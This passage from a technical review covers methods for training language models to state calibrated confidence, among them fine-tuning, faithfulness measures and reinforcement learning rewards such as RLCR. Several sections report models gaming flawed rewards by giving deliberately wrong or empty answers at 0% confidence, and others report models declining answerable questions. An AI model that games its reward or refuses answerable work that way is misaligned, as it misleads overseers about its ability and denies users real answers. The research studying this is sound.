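Qwen's training also stopped well short of the result in the proof. On new HotpotQA questions, Qwen got 29% right and had an ECE of 0.421, so its average stated confidence was probably about 70%. Stating 29% confidence for every answer would almost certainly have given a lower loss. The proof describes the minimum of the loss, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it depends on the data, the model and the details of training.

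The choice of training questions matters too. When Llama was trained on GSM8K instead, its ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but rose from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA. The skill carried over better to other ways of stating confidence. Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in ordinary sentences, then had GPT-4o convert these to percentages. The average AUROC was 0.682, about the same as when Llama stated its confidence as a number, and the ECE was 0.148.

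Much of the gain seems to come from better use of information the model already had. Li and colleagues also left Llama unchanged and trained only a new output layer, which took the model's activations at the end of its reply as input. This layer had an average ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656, which closed most of the gap between the untrained model and ConfTuner. That fits Miao and Ungar's view that the stated number poorly reflects a better internal signal.

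Another test weakens the case that the trained percentages reflect self-knowledge. Li and colleagues had the ConfTuner version of Llama rate answers from GPT-4o. Its ratings had a lower average ECE than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (0.097 versus 0.164) and a slightly higher AUROC. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it was judging the answers from outside, like the imagined teacher in the GPT-3 discussion.

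### A failed prediction on Gemma 3 4B

Sampled targets did not work as planned in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, registered the method and the rules for judging it before collecting evaluation data. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set that question's confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The main prediction was that fine-tuning on these targets would make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on 1,000 new questions.

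As planned, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. The table shows the results with this filter and, from a later experiment outside the registered plan, without it. In the control, Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions.

| Gemma 3 4B | AUROC | Accuracy | Near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
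| Registered plan, with filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| No filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| No filter, shuffled targets | 0.501 | – | – |

Under the registered plan, AUROC fell instead of rising, and the rules required stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by writing "95%" for every question.

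Removing the filter gave the model examples of low confidence. Its stated confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones better than the spread of its token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.701. In the control, practice with the format alone had no effect, which shows that the content of the targets mattered.

The repaired model is still not well calibrated. It wrote "5%" for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and "95%" for 498, of which 77% were right, for an ECE of about 0.18. Ordinary fine-tuning is likely to produce such a split because 85% of the questions had a target at one extreme or the other. Relabelling the two numbers as 22% and 77% would fix the calibration on these questions, but the model would still have only two levels of confidence.

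Accuracy also fell by more than seven points, so training changed the answers as well as the confidence. The drop was the same size with the filter, which suggests that wrong answers in the training set were not the cause. Cacioli calls the repair exploratory and tested it on only one model, in one training run.

The study also reports that ten-sample consistency has an AUROC of 0.999 and that training preserved about three quarters of this signal. But the signal is the number of correct answers out of ten, and counting them requires the answer key, so no deployed system could use it. Accuracy on MMLU, which was not in the training data, reportedly rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. However, the reply formats differed so much that each version needed its own program to extract the answers. The control's program could read only 66 of 498 replies, so there is little to compare the gain with.

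### Hedging that matches the model's own variability

All these methods aim to match confidence to accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use a different standard, which they call faithfulness. An answer is faithful if the confidence expressed in its wording matches how consistently the model gives that answer.

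Their measure compares two numbers for each claim. Decisiveness, $d$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. Confidence, $c$, is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict it. For a response with $n$ claims,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|.$$

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and five of the 20 further answers give another year. Its confidence is then 0.75. A flat statement has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 0.75. Adding "I think" might lower decisiveness to 0.8 and raise faithfulness to 0.95. The language model Gemini Ultra rated the decisiveness of the wording and identified the contradictions.

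Faithfulness and calibration require different answers when a model is consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels and repeats one of them every time. A faithful answer would state the falsehood firmly, while a calibrated one would express doubt, which they argue would misrepresent the model's internal state. They also point out that a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones could be calibrated only by hedging all of them equally, which would not help users judge any particular answer. Such a model could still report how much its own answers vary.

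By contrast, a user deciding whether to act on an answer needs its stated confidence to match its likely accuracy. A confident false answer is no more useful to that user when the wording faithfully reflects how consistently the model gives it. The two standards, faithfulness and calibration, agree when the rate at which a model repeats an answer matches the rate at which such answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues found this match in base models giving short answers, but not reliably in chat assistants.

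Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and Natural Questions. They grouped answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged faithfulness across the bins, weighting each bin equally, so that a model could not score well by having many consistent answers. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. Without special instructions, none of the five hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the models were asked to hedge where appropriate, Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70 on PopQA, but most scores stayed below 0.60.

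Even a score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline, but if a model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, hedging every answer at the 50% level would score about 0.75, because the average gap between the hedge and the confidence would be 0.25. *MetaFaith* (2025) adds a rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which gives no credit for hedging every answer equally.

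### Training for faithfulness

Eikema and colleagues developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to hedge according to how much its own answers vary, without using the correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other samples that did not contradict it and looked up a phrase for that share, such as "possible" or "very likely". They then either had another language model work the phrase into the sentence or added a short sentence such as "It is likely." at the end. They fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers so that it would keep giving each one about as often as before.

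The trained version of OLMo 2 13B scored 0.78 on PopQA with hedging phrases inside the sentence and 0.73 with them at the end. The original model scored 0.58 when the prompt asked it to hedge. The scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA were similar. With phrases inside the sentence, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points.

A constant hedge would score 0.75, so the score of 0.78 does not by itself show that the phrases follow the model's confidence. But judging roughly from the published share of each phrase, the model would have scored about 0.63 if it had used the same mix without regard to its confidence, so the phrases do carry information. A version that predicted a number directly scored 0.81, but 98% of its predictions lay between 10% and 70%, and keeping to that range would alone score about 0.70.

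The mapping produces some strange sentences. It assigns "impossible" to confidence of 10% or less and "almost impossible" to confidence above 10% and up to 20%. On PopQA, where the model can answer few of the questions, these two phrases made up 54% of its hedges. According to one sampled reply, it is almost impossible that the director of the film *Anything Else* is Hartman Genus. A reader would take this as a denial rather than a low-confidence guess.

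Eikema and colleagues warn that their models can still be confidently wrong. They evaluate faithfulness, accuracy and changes in the distribution of answers, but not calibration.

### Before or after the answer

In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) aimed to make models' hedging phrases calibrated. They started with the True/False probabilities that Gemini 1.0 models gave to their own answers. They corrected these with a curve fitted to a small set of questions with known answers, then converted them to phrases using a survey of how people understand probability words. After fine-tuning, the phrases were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA. The method depends on the quality of the True/False probabilities, which remained poor on TruthfulQA even after correction, so Chaudhry and colleagues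 left that set out of the training.

They compared phrases placed before, inside and after the answer, and found the lowest calibration error with the phrase after it. They argue that an earlier phrase can affect which answer the model gives, and that it must describe an answer that does not yet exist. Li and colleagues found the same advantage with percentages. Stating confidence before the answer instead of after it raised their trained Llama's average ECE from 0.108 to 0.177 and lowered its AUROC from 0.674 to 0.643. The small loss in AUROC is further evidence that stated confidence depends largely on the question.

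Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did better with phrases inside the sentence, although these often came before the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen…". Eikema and colleagues suggest that natural phrasing is easier to learn. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so the evidence supports placing the phrase last to improve calibration more than it supports doing so as a general rule.

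### What readers take "likely" to mean

A phrase has no error until someone assigns it a number, and the two training methods assign different ones:

| Phrase | Eikema and colleagues | Chaudhry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90–100% | 100% |
| Likely | 55–70% | 75–86% |
| Unlikely | 20–30% | 18–39% |
| Impossible | 0–10% | 0–1% |

Both scales draw on research into how people use these words. If a model trained on the right-hand scale writes "likely" for answers that are right 80% of the time, a reader who uses the other scale will take it to mean about 62%. Chaudhry and colleagues scored their models with the scale they had used in training, so their results leave out this source of error.

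*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration in terms of the reader. A reader sees a paragraph written by the model and then gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. This definition also covers text with many claims, for which a single percentage would make little sense.

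Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled several paragraphs on each topic, had a commercial language model merge them into one, and fine-tuned Llama on the result. The merged paragraph would state a claim with high confidence if it appeared in 90% of the samples. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the paragraph gave to the correct answer. This score is strictly proper, so the best paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities. Smaller language models stood in for the reader during training.

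On TriviaQA, both human and simulated readers made clearly better calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version of Llama 2 trained only to be accurate, and accuracy was at least as good. The improvement extended to science and biomedical questions, tested only with simulated readers, and to short biographies, which were not in the training data. One biography gives 75% confidence that the engineer Rory Byrne was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and includes the phrase "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland".

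The readers were told to ignore what they already knew about a question. Real readers combine a text with their own knowledge, so their forecasts could be worse or better calibrated than those in the experiment.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trains models for a listener, but one who makes a simpler decision. A simulated listener accepts or rejects each answer, and the training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong ones that it rejects. The model can therefore learn to signal confidence through tone and detail as well as explicit phrases. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, and report better calibration with respect to the simulated listener and a large increase in truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

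Models trained with LACIE also declined to answer more often, which avoids errors but can mean fewer right answers. When Li and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with LACIE, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36% to 19%, which may be partly because it declined more often.

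## Rewarding calibrated confidence with reinforcement learning

In 2022, Lin and colleagues called reinforcement learning more principled than their own supervised training. Starting in 2025, several groups added a score for stated confidence to the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason, where the reward doesn't normally depend on stated confidence.

### Why ordinary rewards favour guessing

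Developers train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Software gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, while admitting ignorance gets 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a guess gets the same reward whether the model labels it "99%" or "5%".

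Adam Kalai and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, make a related argument about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Accuracy-based benchmarks give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess. Suppose a model knows 30 of 100 answers. If it declines the other 70 questions, it scores 30. If it guesses on them and gets seven right, it scores 37 and looks better, despite making 63 false statements.

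Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. The guessing model in the example falls from 37 to −152, while the cautious one keeps its 30.

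### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the point for a right answer but subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With $z = 1$ for a right answer, $z = 0$ for a wrong one and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

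The two terms look as if they might conflict, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence in it. Averaging the reward over right and wrong outcomes shows why this does not pay. If the answer's true probability of being right is $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The squared distance is zero when the model states its true probability of being right, so the expected reward is $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability. Claiming 90% confidence in the 60% answer would reduce the expected reward to 0.27. A nonsense answer stated with 0% confidence earns nothing, which is less than the model would earn on average by giving an answer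 that might be right and stating its true probability.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The squared error cannot be swapped for just any proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest confidence. The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, and it has no lower limit. If a right answer also earns one point, the expected reward at honest confidence is

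$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The expected reward for an honest attempt is −0.07 when its probability $p$ of being correct is 60%, and −0.31 when $p$ is 30%. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, since $\ln 1 = 0$. The model therefore does better on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer unless an honest attempt has more than about a 65% chance of being correct.

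The rewards for single answers show where the problem lies:

| Stated confidence | RLCR, right | RLCR, wrong | Correctness plus log score, right | Correctness plus log score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | −1.30 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.89 | −2.30 |

With the log score, a model that states 10% confidence loses much more if its answer turns out to be right than if it is wrong. This matters because of how the reward for honesty changes with $p$. If $V(p)$ is the expected reward at honest confidence, and $R_1(p)$ and $R_0(p)$ are the rewards for a right and a wrong answer stated at $p$, then

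$$V'(p) = R_1(p) - R_0(p).$$

Choosing an answer that is more likely to be correct never lowers the expected reward, provided that right answers receive at least as much reward as wrong ones at every level of confidence. Damani and colleagues show that any proper score can meet this condition if the gap between its penalties for right and wrong answers has an upper limit and the bonus for correctness is large enough. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the result to bonuses that vary with confidence. For a proper reward, checking the condition near 0% confidence is enough, because the gap in favour of right answers only widens as confidence rises.

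The weight on the calibration term also matters. Doubling RLCR's squared error gives an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$ when the model honestly states its probability $p$ of being correct. This reward is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

A model may not learn to fail on purpose even when its reward gives it an incentive to. Damani and colleagues first tested the log version on a guessing game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. The model soon gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. With RLCR's reward, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. But when they trained on HotpotQA, a real question set, the model with the log version did not collapse in this way and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

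Tan and colleagues did find the collapse in real question sets. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with several rewards and split the results by difficulty. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly:

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing evidence, easy | The same, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
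| RLCR | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

On DeepMath, both faulty rewards led the model to stop giving right answers altogether. On HotpotQA with missing evidence, doubling the squared error hurt accuracy most on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. On Big-Math, it made hardly any difference, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. The theory identifies which rewards make deliberate failure worthwhile, but not when a model will learn to do this during training. Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

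A sound reward does not always preserve accuracy, either. One that Tan and colleagues call "Brier-log Hybrid" meets all their conditions, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath questions fell to 33.1%. For answers that are unlikely to be correct, its expected reward at honest confidence is only about half of RLCR's. This gives the model less incentive to solve hard problems, which may partly explain the drop.

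### Scoring an answer already given

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score with no bonus for correctness. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best expected reward is $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at 50% and rises to zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that was free to change its answers would get a higher expected reward by replacing an answer with a 60% chance of being correct with one that is certain to be wrong.

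They prevent this by splitting training into two steps. The model first writes its answer, which becomes part of the prompt for the second step. It then writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only that number is rewarded. Because the answer and its chance of being right are already fixed, the model can improve its score only by changing the number. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the software keeps the confidence used for scoring slightly above 0% and below 100%.

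Damani and colleagues tested why this separation matters. When they rewarded only calibration and let training change the whole reply, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Limiting training to the stated confidence and the analysis before it kept accuracy at 62.0%.

The drawback of this separation is that the reward doesn't improve the answers. Accuracy could still drift, because the network that learns to state confidence also writes the answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found little change, however. On TriviaQA, their main model was right 63.1% of the time both before and after training.

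### Averaging over risk thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Users tolerate different amounts of risk, so the researchers wanted one model that answers when its confidence is at least $t$ and declines otherwise, for any $t$ the user chooses.

They first tried putting a random threshold in each training prompt and applying the matching penalty, but the model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold. It often declined to answer even when the threshold was zero and a wrong answer carried no penalty.

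Their second method has the model state its confidence $c$, after which software decides whether that is high enough to show the answer. To score $c$, they imagine users with every possible threshold. A right answer that a user sees earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If the user's threshold is higher than $c$, the software withholds the answer and the model earns $2t-1$, the amount at which answering and declining are equally good when $p = t$. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives

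$$\int_0^c (2z-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cz - c^2 = z - (c-z)^2.$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward. The derivation shows that a model that maximizes this reward makes good choices for users with all levels of caution. It also suggests variations, such as giving more weight to very cautious and very tolerant users, which turns the average into a bounded version of the log score.

### Results on familiar questions

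Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on either 15,000 problems from Big-Math or a version of HotpotQA with 20,000 examples. Each HotpotQA example came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two needed for the answer. For each question, the model wrote 32 replies, each containing reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence. Training made the replies that scored above the average of the 32 more likely.

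They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The tests used HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and three mathematics sets:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
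| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR and far better calibrated. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE was 37%, the same as its error rate. A model that always claimed certainty would also have an ECE equal to its error rate.

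In the table, RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA is 0.21, only slightly better than the score of about 0.24 it would have got by always stating 62.1%, its true accuracy. Its low ECE therefore comes more from matching its average confidence to its accuracy than from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, the second model distinguished them clearly better than RLCR did, but this approach requires running two large models.

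Most of RLCR's gain in calibration comes from its reward rather than from its prompt, which asks for an analysis of uncertainty. Adding that request to the RLVR model's prompt reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. Leaving out the analysis shortened the RLCR model's replies from an average of 249 tokens to 113.

RLCR improved calibration more for some starting models than for others. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after RLVR. Qwen3-8B's ECE was still 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after RLVR.

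Bani-Harouni and colleagues report stronger results from training on trivia. They used Llama 3 8B and compared their method with prompting and sampling, and with a probe trained on the model's activations:

| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Several guesses, following Tian and colleagues | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
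| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Here the stated confidence did better than agreement among several replies, even though it takes only a few extra tokens to write. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many right answers, the ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082. Other models improved less. After training on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.130, higher than its probe's 0.099.

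Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. With the even spread of thresholds, the model's AUROC was 0.902, compared with 0.786 after ordinary training on correctness. Its calibration error, measured with a form of ECE that uses smooth averages instead of bins, fell from 0.560 to 0.177. GPT-5 was slightly better calibrated (0.160) but separated its right and wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.706). It solved 68% of the problems, while Qwen3-4B solved 39.5%. GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence, whereas Qwen3-4B had trained on similar problems with a reward for calibrated confidence.

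The lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.061, came from a critic rather than from confidence the model stated. A critic is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. Under an ordinary correctness reward, this prediction estimates the chance of success. Wu and colleagues read the prediction at the end of each reply. The critic gives good confidence estimates without extra training, but users see them only if the developer runs it alongside the model.

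Both kinds of reward can also cover more than one statement. Wu and colleagues had the model rate each step of a solution, then combined the ratings and scored the result against whether the final answer was correct. As with the multi-step prompt of Xiong and colleagues, multiplying the ratings gives a low overall figure even when the model is overconfident about each step. Using the lowest rating instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step, and this led to better calibrated ratings for individual steps. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have a model list several answers with a confidence for each. One sample reply gives tuberculosis 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each. They report better calibration for the full set of answers, but on medical diagnosis the first answer listed was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained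 with RLCR to give a single answer.

### Confidence habits inherited from earlier training

Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model already produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before this training, Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 7B and a small Gemma 4 model each stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, whether their answers were right or wrong.

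A short formula explains why this habit persists. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of percentages and writes the $i$-th with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for that percentage and $J$ is the average over the whole list, the push that training gives to the percentage's logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand replies, training barely increases its chance of writing it again, even when 30% is exactly right. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but it still tried few different percentages for each question. Its average confidence on MinervaMath was only 9.7% lower than on the much easier MATH-500, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

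They report that AUROC did not rise during this training, which suggests that the model had only shifted the confidence values it used most often. In their final results, however, RLCR's AUROC across eight mathematics sets was 82.4%, compared with 71.9% for the untrained model, so the model had learned something about which answers should get lower confidence.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning:

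1. The model answers each training question 50 times, which gives its success rate on that question.
2. Each reply gets a target halfway between the success rate and its own result. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%.
3. The researchers select equal numbers of replies for every target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0% or 100%.
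4. The model learns to write the target confidence for all these replies, but it learns the reasoning and answer only from the right ones.

The halfway target avoids a weakness of the GPT-3 study, which gave right and wrong answers to the same type of question the same target. The targets for a question still average 60%, so the best single number for that question does not change. The fourth step keeps the examples of low confidence that Cacioli's filter removed, without teaching the model faulty solutions.

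Wang and colleagues applied CalibSFT before each of five reinforcement learning methods, and it improved average calibration and AUROC for all five. On mathematics, it reduced RLCR's ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% and raised its AUROC from 82.4% to 86.3%. For Rewarding Doubt, the ECE fell from 16.9% to 14.3%. Average accuracy also rose slightly.

### New kinds of questions

Five of the studies trained models on one kind of question and tested them on others. The table covers three of these studies and compares each model with the same model before any of this training:

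| Method and training questions | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| RLCR, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | Five other sets | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | Eight general sets | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
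| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Calibration error fell in four of the five rows, usually by a third to a half. But the RLCR model that had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA had one of 0.21 elsewhere, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are often high in absolute terms. The model also still gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right when questions were unfamiliar.

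The rise in AUROC is smaller and less even, especially after training on mathematics. Some of the remaining gain must therefore come from the model stating lower confidence overall, which helps less where accuracy is high. Damani and colleagues give the example of CommonsenseQA, where their RLVR model, which stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything, looked well calibrated only because it got about 90% of the questions right.

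Reinforcement learning generalized to unfamiliar questions better than the alternatives that had matched it on familiar ones. The second model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge HotpotQA answers had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.58. The probe that had slightly beaten Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.48 on CommonsenseQA. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC on general questions from 65.7% to 61.2%. Combined with RLCR, it raised the AUROC on those questions to 71.3% and cut RLCR's ECE from 31.2% to 18.2%, so the two kinds of training seem to contribute different things.

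Wu and colleagues make the boldest claim about transfer. They tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA's obscure facts and concluded that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The model's ability to rank its answers carried over much better than its stated percentages did. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, above the 0.664 of the much larger Grok-4. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.459, so its stated confidence was still far too high. They describe this error as comparable to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but while it is close to Gemini's 0.451, it is well above Grok-4's 0.307. The model's Brier score was 0.341, whereas writing "6%" after every answer would have scored about 0.05.

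Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, aim directly at overconfidence on new questions. Their model states one confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, and another in its answer, $c_a$. They start from the RLCR reward for $c_a$ and subtract a penalty that depends on the result:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \lambda_2\, c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

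The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set its strength. The idea is that a model should be sure of an answer only if it is also sure of the reasoning behind it. They trained on Big-Math and tested on six sets of other kinds, including trivia and science:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
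| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RLCR | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RL-ARC | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

ECE improved for all three models, but AUROC only for one. The reward itself may explain this, because the penalty makes honest confidence no longer the best choice. If both weights are 1, a model that chooses the two numbers freely gets the highest expected reward from

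$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}.$$

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the reward favours a stated confidence of 58%. This underconfidence reduces calibration error on new questions if the model would otherwise be overconfident on them. Smaller weights also favour underconfidence, but less strongly.

The same study casts some doubt on the claim that RLCR leaves accuracy intact. On mathematics, the Llama model got 59.5% right after RLVR, 56.7% after RL-ARC and 52.1% after RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between RLVR and RLCR was less than one point. The proof about $p^2$ describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach.

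Accuracy on new questions can also suffer because a model reports its answer incorrectly. Damani and colleagues gave one model a short round of supervised training before RLCR on mathematics, and its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

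### Research models and released models

The models trained in these experiments are open and have at most 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues include researchers at ByteDance, which develops its own language models, but they too trained a small Qwen model. The experiments therefore do not show whether any developer has trained a released model with a calibration reward.

Outside tests give only a hint of whether released models were trained with a calibration reward. On BeyondAIME, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with stated confidence in GPT-5 and OpenAI's o4-mini but hardly varied with it in the other leading models. A calibration reward could produce this pattern, but so could other kinds of training.
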